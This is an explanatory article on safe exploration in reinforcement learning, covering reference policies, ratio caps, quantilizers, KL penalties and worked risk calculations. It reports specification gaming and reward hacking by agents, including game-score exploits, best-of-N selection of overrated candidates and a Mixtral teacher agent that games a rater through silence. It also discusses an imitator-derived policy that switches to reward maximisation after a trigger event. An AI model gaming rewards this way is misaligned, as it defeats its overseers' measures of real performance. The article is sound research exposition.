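# Safe exploration from the start of deployment: using a known-safe policy to bound the risk of a new one

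## The problem and what a safe reference policy provides

Safe exploration is the problem of letting an agent try new behaviour without breaking safety constraints while it learns. The agent may be a program that flies a helicopter, a language model that answers medical questions, or a model that proposes protein sequences for a laboratory to make. To improve, the agent must do things it has not done before, and some of them may be harmful. One way to limit the risk is to take a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that is already known to be safe and use it to control how a newer, untested policy behaves.

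Most algorithms in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, work by trial and error. Under a common method called ε-greedy, the agent usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one. A bad action in a video game only lowers the score, but *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2014) observes that the same method may lead to constant crashes on a helicopter. Much of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can always get from any situation to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) notes that under this assumption "every mistake can be recovered from".

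Even a mistake that injures nobody can end an agent's learning, because an operator or regulator may take the agent out of service. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November 2026. Three of the cars had entered an active construction closure, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo reported no injuries or collisions from the construction-zone encounters, but the ban was to last until the company showed effective corrective action. Waymo planned to continue freeway testing only with specialists behind the wheel.

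Repeating old behaviour avoids these risks but also rules out improvement. García and Fernández worked with a helicopter controller that adds random noise to the actions of a safe but mediocre baseline. Without noise, the helicopter never crashes, but the controller never finds a better way to fly. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) reduce this dilemma to the question "How much behavior change is too much?"

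Engineers had studied safe exploration for years before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, made it a standard topic in AI safety. The paper lists it among a handful of research problems and calls it arguably the most studied of them. Amodei and colleagues noted that a little prior knowledge can help a lot. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and hardly needs to know anything about tigers to see that the book is safer. They also described the usual engineering fix, a hard-coded escape such as a helicopter program that gains altitude whenever the ground is too near. This works when the designers can list everything that might go wrong, but for an agent that runs a power grid the list is probably too long to write. They sketched alternatives, including building a baseline policy from demonstrations and limiting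 how far exploration strays from it. Another was to allow only actions from which a trusted policy could recover, so that a helicopter may dive as long as the trusted policy can pull out in time.

A year later, *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a set of small test environments for such problems. It specified that safe exploration requires the agent to respect the constraints during its initial learning period as well as in normal operation.

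### The constrained decision problem

Prinster and colleagues set the problem up as follows. In each round the agent observes a context $x$, such as a user's question or a machine's state, and takes an action $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives, for each context, the probability $\pi(a \mid x)$ of each possible action. The reward $r(x,a)$ measures how well the action serves the task. The loss $\ell(x,a)$ is a number between 0 and a known maximum $B$ that measures how badly the action breaks the constraint; often it is simply 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. The risk of a policy is its expected loss, averaged over the contexts that arrive and over the policy's own random choices. The user states in advance a risk tolerance $\alpha$, the highest risk he or she accepts. The goal is then

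$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[r(X,A)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(X,A)] \le \alpha,$$

where the context $X$ comes from a fixed distribution $p$ and the action $A$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid X)$.

For a language model that answers medical questions, the context is the question and the action is the answer. The reward measures how complete the answer is, and the loss is 1 if it contains a false claim. A tolerance of $\alpha = 0.05$ allows false claims in 5% of answers on average. Suppose the model now in service makes false claims in 2% of its answers. This model is the reference policy, written $\pi_0$. Its risk is 0.02, and the slack is the difference between the tolerance and this risk, 0.03. Its developers have also trained a new model, the optimised policy $\pi_t$, to give fuller answers. Before deployment, nobody knows whether it will make false claims in 1% of its answers or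 10%.

The constraint applies to an average, so a model can satisfy it while consistently failing on one kind of case. If one question in fifty is about a certain rare disease and the model gets all of those wrong, that adds only 0.02 to the risk. A user who cares about such patients in particular has to write the loss or the constraint to account for them.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that keeping reward and loss separate stops an agent from using harmful behaviour to gain a high reward, since no amount of reward offsets a broken constraint.

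A medical answer is a one-off decision if the next question does not depend on it. A helicopter is different, because where it is a second from now depends on what it does at this moment. The standard description of such tasks is the Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c(s,a)$ for each step and a budget for the total over an episode, meaning one run from a starting state to a reset. Wendl and colleagues write the condition as

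$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

*Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) uses fixed-length episodes without a discount. It requires that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the whole learning phase, the policy used in every episode stay within budget.

Episodes make the problem harder for two reasons. First, costs add up, so an expected cost of 0.02 per step comes to 0.4 over twenty steps. Second, the policy affects which states the agent reaches. In one-off decisions, the contexts come from the same distribution whichever policy is acting, so the old and new policies differ only in their action probabilities, which the agent can compute. In an episode, an unfamiliar action can lead to states that the reference policy never reached, where nobody has measured the cost of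 any action.

How strictly the constraint applies over time also matters. Some work only requires the learner to keep the sum of violations small over a long run, so it can violate the constraint early and compensate later. Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, require a safe action in every round, and find that many of the complications of their problem disappear under the laxer rule. Wendl and colleagues also require the agent to keep to the budget in every episode, though it may earn less reward than it could while it learns.

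### Why some prior knowledge is unavoidable

Suppose an agent can take action $a$ or action $b$. One is harmless and the other has a loss of 1, and the agent has no information about which is which. Its first choice therefore can't depend on which action is harmful, so it picks $a$ with the same probability $q$ in both cases. The agent's risk is $1-q$ if $a$ is harmless and $q$ if $b$ is. These add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more, and no algorithm can guarantee a risk below one half on that first decision. A single trial would reveal which action is harmful, but that trial can itself incur the loss.

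Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, describe a more extreme version called the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss. The agent can only guess, so any useful guarantee needs a further assumption. The same argument applies in richer settings. Sridharan and Yoo give the learner a class of candidate constraints that includes the true one. They note that it still can't learn without violations unless it starts with a set of actions that are safe in every context under every candidate. Huang and colleagues make the same point about episodes, and García and Fernández add that an agent exploring at random has to visit a bad state before it can label that state as bad.

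A safe action is therefore necessary, but it may not be enough to learn from. Liaw and Plaut study an agent that can always abstain, for a reward of exactly 0, or commit to an existing task policy, whose reward is at most 1 and may be arbitrarily negative. The agent knows that committing beats abstaining in familiar situations, which they place at the origin of the input space, and that the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Suppose every input over $T$ rounds lies at distance $T$ from the origin. Committing there may earn 1 or $1-LT$, since both are consistent with what the agent knows, and abstaining doesn't reveal which is true. If the agent never commits, it forgoes a total reward of $T$ in the favourable case. If it commits even once, it loses at least $LT-1$ in the unfavourable case. Its regret, the shortfall against the best possible choices, therefore grows at least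 in proportion to $T$ in at least one case, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average regret per round will shrink.

Liaw and Plaut also show that the opposite approach, always committing in the first round whatever the input, can lead to infinite expected regret when very unfamiliar inputs are common enough. Standard algorithms for such problems start this way, by trying each action once.

Both results depend on unbounded losses. Setting a maximum loss $B$ means assuming instead that the worst outcome is only finitely bad and that a small enough share of such outcomes is acceptable. These assumptions suit false claims and failed laboratory syntheses fairly well. For fatal crashes, the user has to either name an acceptable rate or set $\alpha$ so close to zero that very little new behaviour is allowed.

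Cohen and colleagues prove a bleaker result about agents that are guaranteed to eventually behave optimally in any environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything, because an option it has neglected might always be better. So, with probability 1, every event either happens at some point or becomes permanently impossible for the agent to cause. This includes the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or so hampered that it can no longer destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action yields near-perfect rewards forever. More importantly, it depends on the breadth of the guarantee, so designers can avoid the conclusion if they can exclude some environments or if they accept less than optimality. Cohen and colleagues accept less than optimality in their own agent, which leaves exploration to a mentor, does at least as well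 as the mentor in the long run, and defers to the mentor less and less often.

Relying on prior knowledge for safety can also limit what an agent learns. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes an agent that starts with probabilistic beliefs about what its actions will do and avoids any action whose expected risk is above a set maximum. The agent never tries some actions that may be the best available, because its initial beliefs put their risk above the maximum and it gathers no evidence to the contrary. Accurate initial beliefs help with both safety and learning. With a highly accurate prior and a maximum risk of 0.0033, the agent almost never entered an unsafe state, and it came close to optimal behaviour faster than in any other set-up tested.

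### What a reference policy supplies

A safe policy is a convenient form of prior knowledge because it does not require a complete description of the world. Someone only needs grounds for believing that one particular way of behaving keeps the risk low. Designers can use the safe policy for three separate purposes: to limit how far the new policy departs from it, to provide records, or to take over in an emergency.

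Limiting how far a new policy may depart from the reference policy assumes that behaviour close to safe behaviour should be nearly safe. In García and Fernández's controller, the amount of noise sets the limit. With a little noise, the controller finds slightly different routes to the goal, and with a lot, it finds more of them but also does more damage. For policies that assign probabilities to actions, the natural limit is on how much more likely an action may be under the new policy than under the reference policy.

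The records are the contexts, actions and losses logged while the reference policy was in service. They are direct evidence about the old policy, and reweighting them gives evidence about the new one. If the new policy gives a certain kind of answer twice as often as the old one, each recorded answer of that kind counts double in the estimate. This works because, as Prinster and colleagues stress, the agent does not know how the world will respond to an action but does know exactly how often each candidate policy would take it. The records contain nothing about actions the reference policy never took. Prinster and colleagues' method, conformal policy control, uses such records to decide how far the new policy may depart from the reference policy.

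The reference policy can serve as a fallback that takes over during operation. García and Fernández's agent stores the states it has encountered, and when the current state is further than a set distance from all of them, the agent treats it as risky and lets the reference policy act. Wendl and colleagues' method adds the cost so far in the episode to a conservative forecast of the remaining cost, and hands control to the reference policy when the sum reaches the budget. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), the fallback is a human mentor, to whom the agent defers when every action looks worthless under the worst world-model it still considers plausible.

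A policy that suits one of these uses may be useless for another. To enforce a limit on probabilities, the agent must be able to compute how likely the reference policy was to take a given action. This is easy when the reference policy is a language model and infeasible when it is a human driver, though a human driver can still be an excellent fallback. Using records requires that someone logged the losses. In Liaw and Plaut's model, abstaining leaves no useful records because it reveals nothing about the results of acting. A fallback must be available when the decision is made and able to handle whatever state the new policy has put the system in. For one-off decisions, it must also come before the action, because nobody can take back an answer that a patient has already read.

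### Where reference policies come from

The most solid source is an earlier deployment. Huang and colleagues observe that many engineering systems already run on solutions that their operators have verified as safe, even if they are suboptimal. Their examples are rule-based controllers for self-driving cars and expert-guided procedures for running mobile-phone networks. The claim of safety rests on measured results, and the records usually exist already, but the results apply only to the conditions in which they were measured.

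If no such system exists, a learner can imitate people. García and Fernández build their baseline by storing state-action pairs from demonstrations and repeating the action from the nearest stored state. Prinster and colleagues mention a related option, training a generative model on known safe actions so that it produces similar ones. But an imitator only approximates the expert, and the demonstrations may not cover the states where its small errors matter most, so its risk should be measured separately.

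As a third option, developers can train a cautious policy in a simulator and transfer it to the real system, provided they have some idea of how wrong the simulator may be. Wendl and colleagues formalise this with a nominal model and a bound on the gap between simulation and reality, and require the policy to stay within budget in every environment the bound allows. They treat a fixed set of old data similarly, learning a model from it and penalising the policy for going where the data do not reach. In both cases the reference policy's safety is deduced from a model, and the deduction fails if the true gap is larger than assumed.

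### What counts as safe

Researchers differ in what they assume about the safe policy. Prinster and colleagues make the weakest assumption, which is that the true risk of $\pi_0$ is at most $\alpha$. Any existing policy that meets this bound qualifies, even one that picks actions uniformly at random. A user who knows little can set $\alpha$ high enough for some reasonable baseline to qualify, but a higher $\alpha$ gives a weaker guarantee.

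Many episodic algorithms need a reference policy whose risk is strictly below the limit, by an amount known in advance. Huang and colleagues require its expected cost to be at most $\tau-\kappa$, where $\tau$ is the budget and $\kappa$ is a positive number that the agent knows. The medical model with a risk of 0.02 would pass at a tolerance of 0.05, but one with a risk of exactly 0.05 would fail, even though it meets Prinster and colleagues' requirement. Some recent work also imposes a margin on the new policies. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm executes satisfies every constraint with a margin, including the slightly altered policies it runs only to gather information.

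A third standard accounts for uncertainty about the environment. Wendl and colleagues require their prior policy to stay within budget under every model of the environment that is plausible at the outset. Suppose two models fit what the designers know, and a policy has a risk of 0.02 under one and 0.07 under the other. At a tolerance of 0.05 the policy fails, even if the first model is correct. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a margin to this standard. The algorithm samples a finite number of models, and the prior policies must stay below the budget by a fixed amount under each. As long as the underlying confidence bounds hold, the set of policies that the algorithm considers safe can then never become empty. This standard is demanding, and it protects only against the possibilities that the designers included in their models.

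Other researchers require only that the new policy do no worse than current practice. Liaw and Plaut cite several papers of this type, in which the agent's reward has to exceed that of a fixed baseline. This standard avoids having to name an acceptable rate of harm, but it allows as much harm as current practice does. If doctors or an older system give false information in 8% of cases, a new model that does so in 7% passes, although it would fail at a tolerance of 0.05. The relative standard is stricter than that tolerance when current practice errs in only 2% of cases, since a model that errs in 4% then fails the comparison but meets the tolerance. When the harm is measurable, a user can turn the relative standard into an absolute one by setting $\alpha$ to the risk of current practice. The existing policy then qualifies as safe with zero slack, which is enough for Prinster and colleagues'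 definition but too little for any algorithm that needs a margin to begin exploring.

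## Limiting how far the new policy may depart from the safe one

A cap on the likelihood ratio (the new policy's probability of an action divided by the reference policy's probability of it) turns closeness to a safe policy into a bound on risk. Suppose that in every context no action is more than $c$ times as likely under a policy $\pi$ as under $\pi_0$. Since the loss is never negative,

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_{X}\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,\ell(X,a) &\le \mathbb{E}_{X}\sum_a c\,\pi_0(a\mid X)\,\ell(X,a)\\ &= c\;\mathbb{E}_{X}\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid X)\,\ell(X,a),\end{aligned}$$

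so the risk of $\pi$ is at most $c$ times the risk of $\pi_0$.

The medical model from the previous section makes false claims in 2% of its answers, and the tolerance is 5%. A cap of $c = 2.5$ therefore keeps any new model within the tolerance, without anyone having to identify the false answers. The cap also limits harms that nobody has thought to measure. If the old model reveals private information in one answer in 10,000, the new one does so in at most one in 4,000.

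The new policy reaches the bound exactly when all the harm comes from actions that it takes $c$ times as often as the reference policy. If the reference policy has no slack, only a cap of $c = 1$ guarantees safety. The new policy must then equal the reference policy, because probabilities that sum to one can't change without at least one of them going up. A cap also rules out every action that the reference policy never takes, however good the action is.

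The ratios between the new policy's action probabilities and the reference policy's multiply over the steps of an episode. If the agent may take each action up to 1.1 times as often as the reference policy, it can make a sequence of twenty actions 6.7 times as likely. Keeping the whole sequence within a factor of 2.5 requires a cap of about 1.047 on each step.

### Quantilizers

The best-known use of this bound in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, is the quantilizer. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper, *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*. Taylor was concerned about a powerful agent maximising a score that leaves out something its operators care about. MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, gives the example of an agent that has to make money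 on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer ranks actions by their score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of a reference distribution $\pi_0$, such as the distribution of actions a human would take. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the exact rule, under which every action above the cut-off gets probability $\pi_0(a)/q$, the action at the cut-off gets whatever probability is left, and all lower-scoring actions get zero. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the reference. As $q$ approaches zero, it always takes the highest-scoring action that has any probability under the reference.

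No action is more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the reference, so the expected cost is at most $1/q$ times the reference's. An agent that samples from the top 10% has at most ten times the reference's expected cost, and one that samples from the top 1% has at most a hundred times. Taylor also proved that no strategy can score higher under the same limit. A quantilizer gives the best actions as much probability as the $1/q$ cap allows until the probability runs out. A strategy that exceeds the cap on some action has a weaker guarantee, because all of the hidden cost might lie in that action.

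Carey splits the true value of an action into the score and a hidden part that the designers left out. If the hidden part is never positive and averages $-k$ over the demonstrators' actions, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average score minus $k/q$. Halving $q$ doubles the possible hidden loss, so this raises the guaranteed minimum only if the average score rises by enough to compensate. When all actions score about the same, imitating the demonstrators is better.

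A quantilizer loses its guarantee if the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. The demonstrators' average result may then be acceptable only because a few enormous successes offset some enormous failures, and a quantilizer might keep the failures and drop the successes. Carey proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee in this case. If the hidden benefits are unlimited but the losses are bounded, the best guarantee always comes from either pure imitation or pure maximisation.

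Carey also tested quantilizers on three modified games. In Mountain Car the score rewarded being far to the right, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In Hopper the score rewarded forward lean, and the maximiser leaned forward and fell over. In Video Pinball the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it could bounce indefinitely. Quantilizers that learned from human play did better than the maximisers in all three games. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. Only Video Pinball had a theoretical guarantee. The agents only approximated the true quantilizer from a limited number of recorded games, which may explain part of the gap.

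One objection to any agent that aims for "good enough" is that it might build a maximiser to do the job, since maximising is a very effective way to be good enough. MIRI replies that handing the task to a maximiser isn't an effective way to quantilize. A quantilizer will almost never do this if people in the reference distribution almost never do it.

Repeated decisions are a more serious problem. Five decisions with $q = 0.1$ can make a particular sequence 100,000 times as likely as under the reference, and Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The agent could quantilize once over complete plans, which keeps the factor at ten, but this requires knowing how likely the reference is to follow each complete plan. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to tasks with many steps under an independence assumption about costs. It gives a polynomial-time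 algorithm, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary optimisation.

Some critics doubt that quantilizing limits a very capable agent. They argue that a quantilizer is about as powerful as a perfect optimiser whose strategy must fit into $\log_2(1/q)$ bits. When $q$ is one in a million, that is about 20 bits, and a short command might be enough to start a dangerous program. They assume a reference distribution that favours strategies with short descriptions. If the reference is built from human behaviour, the cost bound still holds, but the protection it gives depends on the assumption that people rarely start such programs.

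A designer also has to choose $q$. The agent is mediocre if $q$ is too large and may pick mostly harmful actions if $q$ is too small. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* discusses a variant that derives $q$ from theory, so the designer doesn't have to pick it by hand.

Many developers already use a relative of the quantilizer, best-of-$N$ sampling. The system draws $N$ candidates from a base policy and uses the one with the highest predicted score. An action can be chosen only if it is among the candidates, so its probability is at most $N$ times its probability under the base policy. The ratio bound therefore applies with $c = N$, but it is loose for large $N$. At $N = 75$, it guarantees that the risk stays within a 5% tolerance only if the base policy's risk is below 0.07%. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a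 study of models that turn images and instructions into actions, found that as $N$ grows, the selection increasingly favours candidates whose predicted scores are too high. Spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates hedges against this, since a single overrated candidate no longer decides the outcome.

### The limited policy

A quantilizer needs a score for every action. Prinster and colleagues start instead from an optimised policy that somebody has already trained, by whatever method, and cap its probabilities:

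$$\pi_t^{(\beta)}(a\mid x)=\frac{\min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big)}{\psi(x)},\qquad \psi(x)=\sum_a \min\big(\pi_t(a\mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_0(a\mid x)\big).$$

Here $\beta$ is the ratio limit, and dividing by the normaliser $\psi$ makes the probabilities sum to one again, which gives the limited policy. A very small $\beta$ gives back the reference policy, because every action then hits the cap and the rescaled probabilities equal those of $\pi_0$. A very large $\beta$ leaves the optimised policy unchanged.

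Take an agent with three possible actions in a single context:

| Action | $\pi_0$ | $\pi_t$ | Ratio $\pi_t/\pi_0$ | Chance of harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 1 |
| b | 0.08 | 0.50 | 6.25 | 0.02 | 2 |
| c | 0.02 | 0.40 | 20 | 0.50 | 3 |

Action b is a real improvement, with twice the reward of a and little more harm. Action c has the highest reward and does harm half the time. With $\beta = 3$, action a keeps its 0.10, b falls from 0.50 to $3 \times 0.08 = 0.24$, and c falls from 0.40 to $3 \times 0.02 = 0.06$. These add up to 0.40, and dividing by 0.40 gives 0.25, 0.60 and 0.15. The risk is $0.25 \times 0.01 + 0.60 \times 0.02 + 0.15 \times 0.50 = 8.95\%$. Other limits give the following results:

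| Policy | a | b | c | Largest ratio to $\pi_0$ | Bound on risk | Actual risk | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 1 | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.12 |
| $\beta = 0.6$ | 0.625 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 3.75 | 7.7% | 5.0% | 1.45 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 5 | 10.3% | 6.3% | 1.60 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 7.5 | 15.5% | 8.95% | 1.90 |
| $\beta = 5$ | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 8.3 | 17.2% | 9.8% | 2.00 |
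| $\pi_t$ | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 20 | 41.2% | 21.1% | 2.30 |

At $\beta = 3$ the agent gets about two thirds of the possible gain in reward while taking on a little over a third of the added risk. This is mainly because the cap reduces c, which has a ratio of 20, more than it reduces b.

With a limit of $\beta = 3$, an action can be up to 7.5 times as likely as under the safe policy, not just three times, because rescaling raises every probability and makes the true cap $\beta/\psi = 3/0.40$. Even $\beta = 1$ allows a fivefold increase. If the two policies overlapped by only 1% in some context, $\beta = 1$ would allow a hundredfold increase there. A user who doesn't divide $\beta$ by $\psi$ when bounding the ratio will underestimate the risk, and a strict tolerance may need a $\beta$ well below 1.

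At $\beta = 3$, the limited policy in this example is the same as a quantilizer with $q = 1/7.5$ that ranks the actions by reward. Both give c and b 7.5 times their reference probabilities and leave the remaining 0.25 to a. They agree because the cap binds on both of the higher-reward actions. Above $\beta = 6.25$, the cap no longer binds on b, and the two methods give different policies.

The ratio bound is safe but stricter than necessary. To guarantee a risk of at most 5% from the bound alone, the user would have to set $\beta$ to about 0.32, which gives a reward of 1.29 and an actual risk of only 3.6%. Someone who knew the harm rates could meet the same limit with $\beta = 0.6$ and get a reward of 1.45. Nobody knows these rates in practice, so Prinster and colleagues choose $\beta$ using the reference policy's records.

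### Drawing actions from the limited policy

With three actions, the agent can compute $\psi$ by adding three numbers, but a language model has too many possible answers to sum over. Prinster and colleagues avoid the sum by using an old technique called accept-reject sampling. It draws a candidate from a policy that is easy to sample from, keeps it with a certain probability, and otherwise draws again. The candidates can come from either policy.

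If the candidates come from the optimised policy, the agent accepts each with probability $\min(1,\ \beta\pi_0/\pi_t)$. At $\beta = 3$ it always accepts a, accepts b 48% of the time and accepts c 15% of the time. Overall it accepts $\psi = 40\%$ of candidates, so it needs an average of 2.5 candidates per action. If the candidates come from the reference policy, the agent accepts each with probability $\min(1,\ \pi_t/(\beta\pi_0))$. At the same $\beta$ it always accepts b and c but accepts a only 3.7% of the time. The overall acceptance rate is $\psi/\beta = 13.3\%$, or an average of 7.5 candidates per action. Both procedures produce the same limited policy.

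Sampling from the reference policy $\pi_0$ takes fewer candidates when $\beta$ is below 1, and sampling from the optimised policy $\pi_t$ takes fewer when $\beta$ is above 1. At $\beta = 0.6$, the agent needs on average 3.75 candidates from $\pi_0$ or 6.25 from $\pi_t$. The average number of draws from the reference policy always equals $\beta/\psi$, the true cap on the ratio.

For a language model, the extra computation can matter. If every answer is 500 words long, 7.5 candidates means writing 3,750 words to deliver 500, and both models have to compute the probability of every candidate. The agent also has to finish an answer before it can decide whether to accept it, so the user can't start reading while the model writes. But the agent never acts on a rejected candidate, and the developers can change the limit without retraining anything.

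At intermediate values of $\beta$, drawing candidates from either policy alone can be inefficient. Prinster and colleagues suggest drawing from a mixture of the two and shifting the mixture toward the policy whose candidates the agent accepts more often. They also describe a Metropolis–Hastings sampler, which compares each candidate only with the current one and so doesn't need a bound that holds for all actions. Unlike accept-reject sampling, which is exact, it only approaches the right distribution over many steps.

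### KL penalties and trust regions

Most developers limit departure in a looser way. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference is the average of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, taken over the new policy's own actions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. In a KL penalty, training maximises the reward minus a weight $\lambda$ times this divergence. Developers commonly use such penalties when they train language models on human feedback. Trust-region methods instead limit how far each training update can move from the current policy. Because the current policy changes with every update, many small steps can add up to a large departure from the original one. Fifty updates that each raise an action's probability by 5% make it 11.5 times as likely.

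A cap of $c$ on the ratio implies that the KL divergence is at most $\log c$, but a small divergence does not imply a small ratio. Suppose the reference policy takes a harmful action once in 10,000 decisions and the new policy takes it once in 100. The harm has risen a hundredfold, and the divergence is

$$0.01\log 100 + 0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.9999}\approx 0.036 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy that used to choose evenly between two harmless wordings and now chooses one of them 63% of the time has about the same divergence. Averaging over contexts can hide even larger changes. If, for one question in a thousand, the policy now always gives an answer that it used to give one time in a thousand, the divergence is 6.9 nats for that question but only 0.007 nats averaged over all questions.

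In the three-action example, the policy that maximises reward minus a KL penalty has probabilities proportional to $\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\lambda}$. When $\lambda$ is about 0.56, its average reward is 1.9, the same as the limited policy's at $\beta = 3$. But it takes action c 34% of the time instead of 15%, and its risk is 17.7% instead of 8.95%, even though its divergence from the reference is smaller (0.87 nats against 1.19).

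Limiting total variation distance, the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, works even worse in this example. The smallest change that reaches a reward of 1.9 moves a probability of 0.39 from action a to action c, for a risk of 21.2%. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove more generally, in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, that under a limit on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the reward gain probability.

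The comparison depends on c being the harmful action. If b were the dangerous one, the ratio cap would lead to the highest risk of the three. The ratio cap does better in the worst case. At a reward of 1.9, it can multiply any harm by at most 7.5, while the KL penalty can multiply some harms by 16.8 and the limit on total variation by 20.5.

These looser limits can still bound risk when the tolerance is generous. The risk can't rise by more than the maximum loss $B$ times the total variation distance, so the medical model could change 3% of its behaviour and stay within 5%. This kind of bound is nearly useless for rare disasters, because the policy could change only 0.01% of its behaviour if a one-in-10,000 event had to stay below two in 10,000. A ratio cap of 2 gives the same protection and lets up to half of the behaviour change.

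Prinster and colleagues raise the more practical problem that users know what failure rate is acceptable but can't tell what failure rate a penalty weight such as 0.56 will produce. To find the right weight, developers have to deploy policies with several weights and see how often each one fails, which risks the failures they wanted to avoid.

### When the reference is a learned imitator

Cohen and colleagues studied what happens when the reference is a model that has learned to predict a trusted policy. Language models are the main example. Developers train a base model to predict human text, then use reinforcement learning with a KL penalty to keep the new model near the base model. The penalty measures distance from the base model rather than from the humans it imitates, so it may not prevent the new model from doing something terrible, even if humans would never do it.

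The problem arises partly because KL divergence is not symmetric. Training on demonstrations ensures that the imitator gives decent probability to whatever the humans do, but hardly penalizes it for giving a little probability to things they never do. Suppose humans never take some action and the imitator takes it half a percent of the time. The divergence from the humans to the imitator is only 0.005 nats. If a new policy copies the imitator exactly, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but the divergence from the new policy to the humans is infinite.

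The problem grows in unfamiliar situations. Cohen and colleagues prove this for an idealised imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrator and gives more weight to shorter programs. For any such model, the imitator also considers a version with the added instruction "after event $E$ happens, switch to the policy that earns nearly maximal reward". If $E$ has never happened, both versions have predicted the data equally well, so the imitator gives the altered one at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original, where $\Delta$ is its extra length in bits. An agent can therefore wait for $E$ and then switch, with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about $\Delta$ bits. This bound is small if the event, the reward and the near-maximal policy are all simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how safe the human demonstrators were.

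More training data helps very little. Events that have already happened are no longer new, but other simple events still have not happened. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity.

They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model from 2023. An agent played a teacher chatting with a student, who was played by the unmodified Mixtral model. An automatic rater rewarded the agent according to how positive the student's replies sounded. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Each chat was 256 tokens (word fragments) long, and the agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to give empty replies too. The agent used most of its budget at the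 start to establish this silence, and continuing it used very little more. With 10 nats, it attempted the same strategy with moderate success.

GPT-3.5-turbo rated the teaching in the unmodified model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89% of pairs, and above the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Longer chats with the same total budget had a lower divergence per token, but the agent gave empty replies as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should measure the divergence over a whole episode.

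With a budget of 10 nats, the new policy can always show any behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 episodes, since $e^{10} \approx 22{,}026$. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher would keep ignoring a student in even one in 22,000 real teaching conversations. The agent had found a behaviour to which the imitator assigned some probability but which human teachers practically never show. Silence is a simple policy, but the models were too weak to test the theory's broader claim that nearly optimal policies are simple in general.

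A ratio cap for the whole conversation would have contained this failure better than the KL budget did. If the imitator falls silent in one chat in 22,000, a cap of 7.5 lets the new policy do so in at most one in about 2,900. But the cap lets the new policy make the imitator's other mistakes up to 7.5 times as often too, so the new policy's safety depends on how risky the imitator is. Developers can measure an error that happens in 2% of answers, but they can't easily measure a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in a situation that has not yet come up.

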